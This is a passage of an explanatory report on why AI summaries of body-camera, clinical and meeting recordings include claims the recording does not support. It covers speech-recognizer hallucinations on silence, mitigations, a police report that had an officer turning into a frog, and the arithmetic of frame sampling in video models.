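# Keeping summaries of audio and video within what was recorded

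## What a recording can support, and how a summary goes beyond it

AI systems now draft written summaries of audio and video recordings, such as notes of medical consultations, minutes of meetings, and police reports based on body camera footage. Most of these systems use a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, and often on sound and images, to produce likely text. In medicine and policing, the summary can go into an official file, where people who never play the recording will act on it.

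A recording is the audio and video that the sensors captured and stored, which is always less than what happened. Microphones miss words, cameras face the wrong way, and people start recording late. A language model can fill these gaps with plausible text because it has learned strong expectations in training about how a consultation or a traffic stop usually goes. These expectations, which the model has before it processes any particular recording, are called its prior, and they are the source of much of what a summary adds to the recording.

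### From event to record

When an officer walks up to a front door wearing a body camera, the camera records only what is in front of her and the sounds loud enough for its microphone to pick up. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, treats every video as a partial trace like this, from which a model must estimate the world that produced it. Occlusion, camera motion, editing and missing senses keep parts of that world out of the trace.

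The device's settings then determine what it writes to the file. Some body cameras save a stretch of video from before the officer presses the button. The Minneapolis Police Department's glossary entry *BWC Pre-Event Recording* describes this stretch as preset to picture only, so the file opens in silence. Axon's *Device Audit Trail* for one camera, an exhibit in a New York court case, contains the line "Pre-event Audio Recording Disabled". The missing audio is therefore documented in the device's log, but a summarizer that receives only the video file does not get the log.

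Next, software selects what the model will receive. In frame sampling, it passes on only some of a video's still images. Google's *Video understanding*, the developer guide for its Gemini models, gives a default of one frame per second. The software turns each frame into 66 or 258 tokens (the units a model computes with), depending on the resolution setting, and each second of sound into 32. Other systems first transcribe the speech and pass on only the words, so the model receives neither the tone of voice nor any images.

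The model generates text from the tokens or the transcript. A person then reads the draft, perhaps corrects it, and signs it. That person often attended the event and can draw on their memory of it, which the model never had. Policy options from the US Department of Justice differ on how officers should combine memory with footage. Under one option, officers can view the recordings after writing a report and supplement it, noting what they added or changed. Under another, they may always watch the recordings before they write.

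### Three kinds of coverage gap

A coverage gap is a stretch of time, a place or a sense (sight or hearing) for which the summarizer had no usable evidence. A gap can arise at several points between the event and the record, and the remedy depends on where it arose.

Some evidence is never recorded. According to the New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's Oversight of the Body-Worn Camera Program* (2025), the police department could find no footage for 4,319 incidents, 36% of a sample of more than 12,000. Some of that footage may once have existed, but a summarizer can't use it either way. Officers also started the camera late or stopped it early in 1,436 (18%) of the almost 8,000 instances that reviewers checked for timing. In a small audit of one Philadelphia police district, covering 33 videos from 23 incidents, the Citizens Police Oversight Commission (2026) found that most officers who were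 on scene with a camera did not use it as the rules require.

A camera also misses things while it is running. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,721 questions about 598 short clips of everyday activity and, when a clip did not settle the answer, recorded the reason. In 392 cases the relevant detail was out of frame or hidden behind something. In 303 it came before or after the clip. In 364 it was in view but too small or too blurred to make out, like the product name on a bucket's label. No model can recover a label that the lens did not resolve or a word that no microphone picked up. The honest course is to leave such details out or say that they are missing.

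Other evidence is in the file but never reaches the model. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 21,600 in 12 minutes, but a model that receives one frame per second gets only 720. A shove that lasts half a second can fall between two of those frames, and Google warns that fast action may lose detail at this rate. Several recent Gemini models also offer an "agentic" mode, in which the model moves around the video and loads the frames, sound or transcript it needs for the request. This makes better use of long recordings, but the model's choices then determine what goes unexamined. In both cases the evidence is still in the file, so someone can run the summary again with more frames or play the recording.

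A model can also misperceive evidence that it received. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) traces such errors to two kinds of failure inside a model. In an encoding failure, the model never builds a usable internal representation of the signal. In a prior override, the model builds one, but expectations or a user's assertion then outweigh it. The researchers tested for the two failures in one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained a simple classifier to detect the relevant fact in the model's internal activity at six successive stages. For an encoding failure, the classifier stayed near chance at every stage. For a prior override, it detected the fact at the vision encoder, where images enter, and fell to chance only in the late layers of the language model. Intervening late in the process might recover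 an overridden signal, but a signal that the model never encoded requires a better encoder. A reviewer who has the recording can catch both kinds of error, because the recording contains the evidence.

### Supported, contradicted and extrinsic claims

To compare a summary with its recording, a checker (a person or a model that judges support) first splits the summary into claims, which are statements that can each be judged separately. The usual labels for unsupported claims come from research on text. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to mark every span in one-sentence news summaries that the article did not support. They sorted these "hallucinations" by origin. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article. For example, one program called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when the article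 named him as a likely candidate for the job. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the article lacks, such as the first name "Nigel" for a politician called Zac Goldsmith.

Later work tightened "intrinsic" to mean that a statement contradicts its source, and carried both terms over to sound and images. This gives three labels for claims about a recording:

- A supported claim is one that a careful person could confirm from the recording alone.
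- A contradicted claim conflicts with the recording.
- An extrinsic claim is one that the recording neither supports nor contradicts, whether or not it is true.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) puts this in logical notation for text. A document *D* supports a sentence *s* if *D* ⊨ *s* and contradicts it if *D* ⊨ ¬*s*, where ⊨ means "logically implies". If neither holds, the sentence is extrinsic. Video is not a set of sentences and implies nothing in this strict sense, so the definition for recordings relies on what a careful person could confirm from the whole recording, not just from the part the model received. A claim about the half-second shove can therefore count as supported even if the model received no frame of the shove and guessed.

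Omission is a separate fault, in which the summary leaves out something important from the recording. It can occur even when the recording supports every claim in the summary.

Papers define "hallucination" differently, so the word is a poor guide. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines video hallucinations as plausible outputs that contradict the observable evidence in the video. Read literally, this excludes an event invented for a stretch when the lens was covered, because nothing observable contradicts it. Yet the same survey has a category called content fabrication for events that a model infers from a familiar object or setting without seeing them occur. Leaving these out would be a serious omission, because extrinsic claims, which the source neither supports nor contradicts, can be more common than contradictions. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044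 sentences from machine summaries of text, by models up to GPT-5. About 21% fell into the classes that correspond to extrinsic claims, while roughly 3% contradicted the document.

Researchers disagree about how much a careful person may infer. A man on a recording says good night, a door closes, and the summary reads "he went home". The checking rule in *AgenticSum* (2026), a system for clinical summaries, would reject that sentence because it rejects any statement that requires inference, clinical reasoning or prior medical knowledge. *Averaging Bias* (2026) uses a prompt that also accepts what the source "trivially" entails; "he left" might pass there, but "he went home" probably would not. Maynez and colleagues accept anything a reader can infer from the document, without setting a threshold for how strong the inference must be. Ding and colleagues added a middle category for sentences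 that follow only with outside knowledge, and about 9% of their sentences fell into it. For example, one article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times, which follows only if the reader knows that the jacket is awarded for winning the Masters. For summaries of meetings, *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) treats common-sense inference as a separate source of ambiguity. The argument for strictness is that each permitted inference allows the prior to add content that was not recorded, such as where people usually go after they say good night. The argument against it is that a summary can hardly avoid inference, since even "a door closed" is inferred from a sound. Where a study draws the line also affects the error rate it reports, as the research on medical notes shows.

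### Why a true statement can still be a fault

An extrinsic claim can be true. The journalists who wrote the original summaries in Maynez and colleagues' data knew things that the articles did not mention, and 73% of their summaries contained extrinsic material, such as the year of an election. The researchers concluded that such additions are acceptable if they are accurate and improve the summary, but noted that their field had reached no consensus on this.

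For a news digest, they may well be right, because the reader wants to know about the world and can look up the year of an election. Readers of a police report or a medical note weigh it as evidence, partly because it is based on a recording. Few people can look up what a man muttered on his doorstep. A sentence that supplies an answer missing from the recording gains credibility from evidence that does not exist.

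The harm is easiest to see when people disagree. A resident might complain that an officer never gave her name, and the officer might cite the report's statement that she did. If the camera was recording without sound at that moment, and the model wrote the line because officers usually introduce themselves, the report appears to corroborate the officer's account but adds no evidence for it, even if she is telling the truth.

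Deleting a true statement can make the record worse, particularly when the person signing remembers the event, but this is a reason to name the statement's source. An officer who remembers giving her name can add that she remembers it, much as the US Department of Justice option has officers mark what they add to a report. A reader can then weigh the statement as memory.

Better models don't remove the problem either. In 2020, more than 90% of the unsupported material from the best system that Maynez and colleagues tested was wrong, which gave an attentive reader a chance of noticing it. Current models guess far better. Zhang and colleagues included 429 questions whose answers were not visible but could be narrowed down from visible clues, and asked each model for a brief answer, as an ordinary user would. GPT-6.1 Terra gave an answer that fitted the clues 85.5% of the time, but it gave such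 an answer and marked it as a guess only 3.3% of the time. It stated the other fitting answers as fact. A guess that fits the clues can still be false, and when it is stated as fact in a finished document, readers can't tell it from an observation.

### An invented example

The following case is invented, including what "really" happened, so that readers can see separately whether a claim is true and whether the recording supports it. An officer visits a woman who has reported damage to her car. The body-camera recording lasts 12 minutes and has three gaps. The first 30 seconds have picture but no sound. From 5:00 to 6:30, the officer's jacket covers the lens, but the microphone keeps recording. At 8:20, a passing lorry drowns out the answer to one of her questions. An AI system drafts a summary that makes ten claims and mentions none of the gaps.

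| No. | Claim in the summary | What the recording contains | Label | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A woman opened the front door to the officer. | Clear picture at 0:15 | Supported | Yes |
| 2 | The officer gave her name and the reason for her visit. | Picture of the woman at the door from 0:15 to 0:30, no sound | Extrinsic | Yes |
| 3 | The woman said that someone had broken her car window. | Clear speech at 0:50 | Supported | Yes |
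| 4 | The woman said that it happened at about nine o'clock. | Clear speech at 3:05: "about ten" | Contradicted | No |
| 5 | The officer photographed the broken window. | Clear picture at 3:50 | Supported | Yes |
| 6 | A man in a green coat came out of the house next door. | Clear picture at 4:30 | Supported | Yes |
| 7 | The man put a metal bar down on the ground. | A clank at 5:40, lens covered | Extrinsic | No: he shut the lid of a toolbox |
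| 8 | The man said that the car had blocked his drive since Sunday. | Clear speech at 7:10 | Supported | Yes |
| 9 | The man said that he had not been drinking. | The officer's question at 8:20, then an inaudible answer | Extrinsic | No: he said that he had drunk two beers |
| 10 | The officer gave the woman a card with a reference number. | Clear picture and speech at 10:40 | Supported | Yes |

The three extrinsic claims (2, 7 and 9) describe moments for which the recording captured no evidence, so playing the file can't settle them. Each has a prompt nearby: a door opening, a clank, or a question that calls for an answer. Claim 4 concerns a different stage of the process, since the woman's words are on the file and anyone who plays it can correct the hour. The officer may approve claim 2 because she remembers introducing herself, and claim 7 because she also heard a clank and has no reason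 to doubt the draft.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that nobody should call a statement a hallucination without first naming a reference world, the body of facts against which the statement counts as true, false or unknown. In their example of a news summary, they assume that the article is "a complete and authoritative description of the events". A recording is never complete, so the choice of reference world changes the verdicts. Judged against the recording, six of the ten claims are true, one is false and three are unknown. Judged against the events, seven are true and three are false. A checker who has only the recording can reach the first tally but not the second, which is available here only because the example is invented. How to score such a summary is a question for the research on counting errors.

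## How speech transcripts acquire words and events that were not there

When a language model summarizes a transcript, it can add things that nobody said or did, and so can the speech recognizer that produced the transcript. The recognizer's additions are harder to find because the language model receives them as ordinary dialogue, and a person who checks the summary against the transcript will find them there too.

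### How a recognizer turns sound into words

Researchers have studied Whisper far more than any other speech recognizer. OpenAI introduced it in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), and anyone can download it. More accurate models now exist, but Whisper is still very widely used. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) counted about 4.6 million downloads a month of its large-v3 version from a single website.

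Whisper first divides a recording into windows of 30 seconds and pads anything shorter. It converts each window into a spectrogram, a grid of numbers giving the loudness of the sound in each of 128 frequency bands from moment to moment. A neural network called the encoder turns the spectrogram into an internal representation of the sound. A second network, the decoder, then writes the transcript one token at a time, a token here being a word or part of a word. If *A* is the encoded audio and *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁ are the tokens written so far, the decoder computes a probability for every possible next token:

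*P*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁, *A*)

In the simplest setting, the software keeps adding the most probable token until that token is an end-of-text marker.

The earlier words help when someone is speaking. If a cough hides part of "appointment", the words "I've made an" make the right completion likely. But silence, engine noise and long pauses carry no information about words, so *A* in effect drops out, leaving the decoder's prior, *P*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁). Once the decoder has written "thanks for", the word "watching" can follow without any help from the sound. The transcript stays empty only if the end marker is more probable than every word at the first step, and Zolkepli describes stopping as the thing Whisper does worst. Relying on earlier words also produces loops, in which a phrase that has already occurred several times becomes the most probable continuation.

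Some recognizers have no such decoder. A connectionist temporal classification (CTC) model maps slices of sound to characters without using the text produced so far. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) ran a CTC model and Whisper large-v3 on 8,732 short clips of city noise. Whisper produced text for 99.97% of the clips, and the CTC model did so for 13.52%. The two models also had different training data, so the decoder may not account for the whole difference.

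### Stock phrases from subtitles

Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio and accompanying text from the internet. The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) notes that nobody guaranteed the text was accurate. Subtitles often include lines that no one speaks, such as the subtitler's credit, and in many videos the speaker thanks the viewer just before the talking stops.

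Whisper can produce stock phrases when a recording contains no speech. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, assembled 301,317 sound files and used their tags to exclude speech, singing and music. Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 40.3% of them. It produced 41,231 different texts, but two phrases, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", made up about 35% of the invented transcripts. "Subtitles by the amara org community" was also among the fifteen most common.

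A reader will notice a subtitle credit in the transcript of a traffic stop, but may miss an invented "okay" or "I'm sorry." Both are on the same list of fifteen, and they would fit almost any pause in a conversation. After an officer's question, an invented "I'm sorry" reads as an apology from the person being questioned.

The length of a gap in speech matters more than the kind of noise in it. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended a set of sounds to fixed lengths, Whisper produced words for 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% of the ten-second versions and 62.3% of the thirty-second versions. The same sound could produce different text at different lengths, so Whisper was evidently not mistaking the noise for particular words. They also added noise to 80 clips of speech that Whisper had transcribed correctly. Loops or known stock phrases appeared in 0.3% of the transcripts when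 they added one second of noise and in 44.5% when they added thirty seconds.

### The 2023 measurements in *Careless Whisper*

The best-known study of the problem, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), used conversations rather than isolated noise. Its 13,140 short segments came from interviews with 437 people, some with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest in a control group. The researchers ran the segments through OpenAI's Whisper service twice in the spring of 2023 and looked for passages where the two transcripts differed and ran longer than what the person had said. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added text about an egg wash.

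Manual review confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true rate was probably higher, because the search would have missed any invention that was the same in both runs. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) describes a fallback that may explain the differences between runs. When Whisper's output scores badly on its own confidence measures, the software begins to pick tokens partly at random.

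Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the invented passages harmful. About 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes; in one, a boy who had merely taken an umbrella went on to kill "a number of people". Another 13% made up names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% borrowed the voice of a broadcaster or website, for instance by thanking viewers. (Some passages fell into more than one group.)

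The inventions were also more common in segments from people with aphasia (1.7%) than in those from the control group (1.2%). Pauses seem to be part of the reason, since 41% of the aphasia group's audio contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% of the control group's. In a statistical model that also included age, schooling and other characteristics, a difference in pausing of that size raised the odds of an invention by about 28%, though the estimate is imprecise.

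When the researchers reran the 187 segments through Whisper in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. They found no invented text when they ran the same segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That conclusion was too strong, because they had selected the segments on which Whisper had failed, so a service that failed on different audio would have looked faultless.

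### What recognizers still do in 2026

Later tests found the problem in other companies' models. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about recognizing whispered speech (not OpenAI's Whisper model), includes a test on noise-only files. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, two recent recognizers built around large language models, each produced text for 25.2% of the files.

That is still well below Whisper's rate. Zolkepli tested large-v3 on 4,421 real recordings in which a separate program had detected no voices, and it wrote words for nearly all of them. On 42 clips of quiet room tone, it wrote words for 61.9% and at least a punctuation mark for the rest. Published rates for the same model vary so widely partly because studies differ on whether a stray full stop counts as an invention.

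Newer recognizers also insert fewer extra words when sound drops out mid-speech. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) blanked out 30% of the audio in about 26,000 spoken sentences. The smallest Whisper model they tested inserted 51,797 extra words, 86% of them in repetitive loops. Whisper large-v3 inserted 10,365, and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B inserted 1,353, with hardly any loops.

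The remaining errors are harder to spot, though, than a phrase repeated fifty times. Of Qwen3's insertions, 54% were small grammatical additions and 44% affected the content, and neither kind stands out on the page. A count of insertions also leaves out wrong words that replace spoken ones. The blanking raised Qwen3's word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) from 4.7% to 33.9%.

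Speech recognizers can also insert words when the audio is clear. Whisper large-v3 inserted 495 words across 511 sentences read in Indian accents, with nothing blanked out. One reader's "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". The newer recognizers inserted less than a third as many words on the same sentences.

How often this happens in tests depends on how the recordings were prepared. Zolkepli searched up to 8,000 clips from each of several collections for loops and for words transcribed where nobody spoke. He found them in 54.70% of clips from a collection of noisy YouTube audio, 2.94% of clips from meetings recorded with distant microphones, and 0.05% of clips from parliamentary speeches. The rate was only 0.41% in a second collection drawn partly from YouTube, because its makers had trimmed the clips to the speech. Officers upload body-camera recordings untrimmed, with the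 drive, the wait at the door and the radio included, so the low rates from trimmed speech are a poor guide to how often these errors will appear in their transcripts.

How a study defines invented text makes a similar difference to the rate it finds. In recordings of company earnings calls, Zolkepli's search found failures in 0.39% of clips. In a dataset of earnings calls used by Jasiński and colleagues, human annotators could mark any invented word, and they flagged 23.8% of Whisper's outputs. Many of those inventions were long, but some were a single "was" or "the".

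### Defences and the speech they lose

The most common defence is voice activity detection, in which a separate program finds the stretches that contain speech and passes only those to the recognizer. When Barański and colleagues tested this on speech with noise added before or after, a detector called Silero cut the share of transcripts with loops or stock phrases from 21.3% to 0.2%, and the word error rate from 104.8% to 8.0%. (The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.) With an older detector, 12.5% of the transcripts still had loops or stock phrases. Results also depend on the noise. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Silero classified only 61% of clips correctly on a collection of everyday sounds.

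Whisper had transcribed the same kind of speech clips without error before anyone added noise, so part of the remaining 8.0% is probably speech that the detector clipped or removed. This is most likely to happen to faint speakers, who on body camera recordings are usually everyone except the officer wearing the camera. Pauses are also lost when the software joins the remaining stretches together, as it did in this test. If a ten-second silence after a question disappears, the next remark looks like the answer.

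Confidence thresholds discard text that the recognizer scores as doubtful. Whisper supplies three such scores: the average probability of its tokens, the probability that the window contains no speech, and a measure of repetition. Jasiński and colleagues trained a simple classifier on all three and obtained an F1 score of 23.6%. (F1 combines the share of inventions found with the share of warnings that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 100%.) A prior can make invented text highly probable, which may be why the classifier performed so poorly. A detector that used the decoder's internal signals scored above 60%, but it still missed about a third of the inventions, and at least three in ten of its warnings were false. Deleting everything it flagged would therefore remove a good deal of real speech, so it would be better to have someone replay the flagged audio.

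A phrase filter deletes known inventions after transcription. Barański and colleagues report that theirs reduced detected inventions to zero, but this was guaranteed because their detector looked for the same loops and phrases that the filter removed. The word error rate, which fell to 17.1%, is more informative. They also had to leave "thank you" off the list because people say it so often, although it made up a quarter of everything Whisper invented. The filter can remove inventions that readers would have noticed, but it misses those that resemble ordinary speech.

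The remaining option is to change the recognizer itself. Wang and colleagues disabled parts of Whisper's decoder one at a time and traced more than three quarters of the text it invented on noise to three of its twenty attention heads, the components that control which earlier tokens influence the next one. They retrained only those three on noise paired with empty transcripts. Whisper then wrote text for 15.51% of the noise clips instead of 99.97%, while its word error rate on audiobooks rose only from 2.12% to 2.19%. Retraining the whole decoder the same way nearly eliminated the invented text but raised the word error rate to 100%. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) instead adjusted the encoder's internal signals, which reduced inventions on non-speech from 86.88% to 27.33%,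 again with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

Audiobooks are a weak test of what retraining costs, since they consist of clear, continuous reading. Zolkepli therefore added a test of whether a model can still transcribe Whisper's stock phrases when somebody really says them. He argues that training on noise alone teaches a model to write less, whether or not anyone is speaking. To counter this, he generated 22,845 clips of synthetic voices saying those phrases and trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they received them. One pair shows the trade-off clearly:

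| Model | Writes words on real audio without voices | Recovers spoken stock phrases | Word error rate on audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3, unchanged | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% |
| Retrained mostly on noise | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% |
| Retrained with the spoken phrases added | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% |

The two retrained models appear identical in audiobook tests, yet one misses nearly half of the spoken phrases and the other misses fewer than a fifth. The *Calm-Whisper* model may also miss speech, a problem that its audiobook tests could not have revealed. Zolkepli's preferred model still produces words for almost half of the recordings without voices, and its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%.

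Which model is better depends on how the transcript will be used. The model that outputs less text omits more speech but invents less. For an official record, omissions would be the lesser problem if the transcript marked them, but a gap looks the same whether nobody spoke or the recognizer missed what they said.

### From transcript to summary

The language model that writes the summary can also fill gaps with what people usually say. In the invented example of the damaged car, the summary stated that the man had not been drinking, although a lorry had drowned out his answer. The recognizer may have written "no" where the noise was, and the language model then reported the transcript accurately. Or the recognizer may have written nothing, and the language model filled in the usual answer, as AI systems that draft medical notes sometimes do. A checker with only the transcript could catch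 the second error but would accept the first as supported.

A recognizer can also replace an unclear word with a likely one, so the transcript reads well despite the error. *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, a linguistic evaluation of a Whisper-based recognizer, grades each wrong word by whether it makes sense in context and whether it changes the meaning. Both matter for human review, because someone checking a transcript by eye will notice nonsense but miss a sensible mistake.

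Even a transcript with every word right can assign the words to the wrong people. If one man in a fight says "He pushed me first" and the software attributes this to the other man, the summary will reverse who accused whom, even though every word was spoken. *AI vs. human transcription*, a study in the *Journal of Experimental Criminology*, compared AI transcripts with human-edited ones for 176 police body-camera videos, about 23 hours of footage from 73 incidents at a large US department. The AI transcripts captured much of the same wording but did noticeably worse at identifying who was speaking, especially in complicated encounters with several people. The study recommends AI transcripts for searching large collections of footage, and human transcription wherever it matters who said what, as it nearly always does in police reports. The finding about wording should be treated with some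 caution because the study used measures of text similarity, and a missing "not" barely changes how similar two long transcripts are.

### The officer and the frog

In December 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, told a local television station that their report-writing software had written that an officer turned into a frog. According to FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, the body camera had recorded dialogue from the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background at a scene, and the software included it in the report as a real event.

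The details are less certain than the many retellings suggest. The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) reports that the Heber City police chief told the city council almost the same story in late October, before his department's trial began. In his version, the report came from his son-in-law's department in West Jordan, and the film was from the *Harry Potter* series. There may have been two such reports, or one that changed as people passed it on, but both versions describe the same mechanism.

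The error lay in treating words from a television as an account of the scene. The recognizer did not have to invent any words, because the film's dialogue was on the recording and a perfect transcript would have included it. Voice activity detection would have let the dialogue through because it was speech, and the confidence values might well have been high, since actors speak clearly. The prior is not an obvious cause either, because an officer becoming a frog is very unlikely in a police report. The recording could have supported a claim that a film was playing, but not a claim that an officer had become a frog.

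The officers caught the mistake because it was absurd. If the television had been showing a crime drama, a line like "he's got a gun" could have entered the report the same way, and it would have looked like the report's most important sentence.

Video of the room might have helped, but it is unclear whether the software had any. Heber City was testing Axon's Draft One, which drafts reports from the camera's audio, and Code Four, which also uses the video. FOX 13 News does not specify which program wrote the line. OECD's *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, names Draft One, but its summary is AI-generated.

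## How video models describe events between or beyond the frames they see

Video might have shown that the dialogue in the frog report came from a television. But a video model receives still images with gaps between them, and it can fill those gaps with likely events, much as a speech recognizer fills silence with likely words. It can also misdescribe events that the frames do show, and the remedies researchers have tried mainly address this second kind of error.

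### The arithmetic of frame sampling

Suppose that a system takes one frame every Δ seconds and that an event lasts *t* seconds. If the event begins at a random moment, the next frame comes somewhere between 0 and Δ seconds later, with every delay equally likely. That frame catches the event if the delay is shorter than *t*, so the chance of catching it is

*P*(caught) = min(1, *t*/Δ)

With 64 frames from a 30-minute recording, Δ is about 28 seconds, and a two-second event has a 7% chance of appearing in any frame. The chances are better for a 12-minute recording, like the one in the invented example of the damaged car, but still poor:

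| Sampling | Gap between frames | 0.5-second event | 2-second event | 10-second event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame per second | 1 second | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 64 frames from 12 minutes | 11 seconds | 4% | 18% | 89% |
| 64 frames from 30 minutes | 28 seconds | 2% | 7% | 36% |

A system needs 900 frames, one every two seconds, to be sure of catching every two-second event in a half-hour video. Google's default of one frame per second gives 1,800 frames, which take up about 119,000 tokens at 66 tokens per frame, or 464,000 at 258.

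Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Caved or Convinced*, express the same relationship as a coverage ratio, ρ = *t*/Δ = *tk*/*L*, where *k* is the number of frames and *L* is the length of the video. An event can fall between evenly spaced frames exactly when ρ is less than 1. For an event of a given duration, this depends on how many frames the system takes per second of video, not on the video's length alone.

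Many disputes depend on more than one event. To tell who pushed first, a model needs a frame of each push, and if each push has an independent 7% chance of being captured, the model gets both only about 0.5% of the time. Even one frame of each may not be enough, since a still image of a hand on a shoulder could show either a push or a greeting. *EchoPrune* (2026), a paper on making video models more efficient, cites the Nyquist theorem, under which a signal must be sampled at no less than twice its highest frequency to be reconstructed perfectly. If a man waves once a second and the system takes one frame a second, his hand is in the same place in every frame, and he seems to be standing still.

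Recent models still do badly on brief events. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 questions whose answers depend on a short moment. The researchers timed the decisive events in 300 of the questions, and 87.7% lasted a second or less. The best of 34 models, Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 39.6% of the questions correctly under strict scoring, which counts a multiple-choice answer only if the model picks the right option in every shuffled order. Sampling frames more densely improved some models, but missing frames explain only part of the failure. When the researchers reviewed a subset of errors by hand, they found many where the sampled frames contained enough for a person to answer.

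### Smoothing over a break in the story

A model that describes several scenes has to connect them, and its prior favours connections that make a coherent story. In *NOAH*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether this leads models to invent events or leave out real ones. They took 1,000 videos and inserted a clip from a different video into each one. They varied the clip's similarity to the rest of the video (high, medium or low) and its position (start, middle or end). This produced nine versions of each video, or 9,000 in all. Each clip was at least an eighth as long as the original video, so that frame sampling would not skip it.

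The models then described the videos, and a language model compared each description with a written list of the events. The table gives average rates for six of the fifteen model versions:

| Model | Frames | Described events that were invented or misread | Original events left out | Spliced clip left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 128 | 9.7% | 15.3% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 128 | 13.6% | 26.3% | 40.1% |
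| Qwen2.5-VL 7B (2025) | 128 | 22.3% | 37.3% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B (2025) | 128 | 24.7% | 39.3% | 34.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B (2024) | 8 | 27.8% | 48.3% | 43.8% |
| Video-LLaVA 7B (2023) | 8 | 52.4% | 78.2% | 85.9% |

Even Gemini 2.5 Flash put at least one invented or misread event into 44% of its descriptions. But these rates include every kind of error, so they don't show how much the splice contributed. To measure that, Lee and colleagues had three of the older models describe eight frames from the original video, then the same eight frames plus one from the spliced clip. The share of invented events rose in all three, but only by 1.6 to 4.0 percentage points (from 48.3% to 52.3% in Video-LLaVA, for example), so most of the invention occurred even without the spliced frame.

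The evidence that models suppress the odd clip is weaker than it looks. LLaVA-NeXT-Video left out the clip's events 68.4% of the time when it received the clip alone and 83.0% of the time when the clip was part of the longer video. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the story's influence, but the model also had much less evidence in the longer video, where it saw one frame of the clip instead of eight.

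They tested whether giving the models more frames would help. When mPLUG-Owl3 went from 8 frames to 64, its rate of invented events fell from 36.7% to 21.5%, and the rate at which it left out the spliced clip fell from 57.2% to 33.6%. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's rate of invented events fell less, from 43.1% to 36.7%, and it left out the clip about three quarters of the time regardless of the number of frames. More frames help, but some models omit an unexpected event even when many frames show it.

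Lee and colleagues acknowledge that splices are less natural than ordinary footage. Body-camera video has no advertisements or cutaways, but it jumps in a similar way when an officer switches the camera off and on again. A summary that fills this gap with "the officer then walked to the car" reports an event the camera did not record, which is the same error as describing spliced clips as continuous action.

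### Expecting what usually happens

A person standing next to a bicycle is often about to ride it, so a model can report that she rode it when she only stood there. *EventHallusion* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) traces such errors to two stages of training. A model learns from text which events people write about most often, and later learns from captioned images which objects and actions usually go together.

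The dataset contains 400 short videos and 711 questions in three groups. In one group, the whole video shows something rare, such as people standing in a traffic lane while a car drives along the pedestrian crossing. In another, a common activity leads to an unusual event, such as a woman on a paddleboard falling into the water. The remaining videos show ordinary events, but the questions ask about a different ordinary event that did not happen. The videos last about 11 seconds on average and each model received at least eight frames, so the input usually included the event needed to answer the question.

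The eight open models, from 2023 and 2024, answered between 33% and 65% of the yes/no questions correctly. GPT-4o answered 91.9%, including every misleading question. When the researchers instead asked for a description of the video, GPT-4o's account matched the unusual event only 48.0% of the time, and the best open model managed 18.5%. Those models are now old, but the difference between the two tasks matters for summaries. Someone who asks "Did anything unexpected happen?" directs the model to the oddity, whereas a request for a summary does not. (A description could fail by leaving the event out as well as by replacing it, a distinction that matters when counting errors.)

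#### Subtracting the prior

One family of remedies, called contrastive decoding, leaves the model as it is and changes how it chooses words. For every possible next word, the software computes one score from the full video and another from a degraded version. A word that scores well even on the degraded version probably owes its score to the prior, so the software subtracts part of that score:

*z*(*w*) = (1 + α) *z*_full(*w*) − α *z*_degraded(*w*)

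Suppose "riding" scores 5.0 on both versions, while "pushing" scores 4.8 on the full video and 3.0 on the degraded one. With α = 0.5, "riding" stays at 5.0 and "pushing" rises to 5.7, so the model writes that the woman pushed the bicycle.

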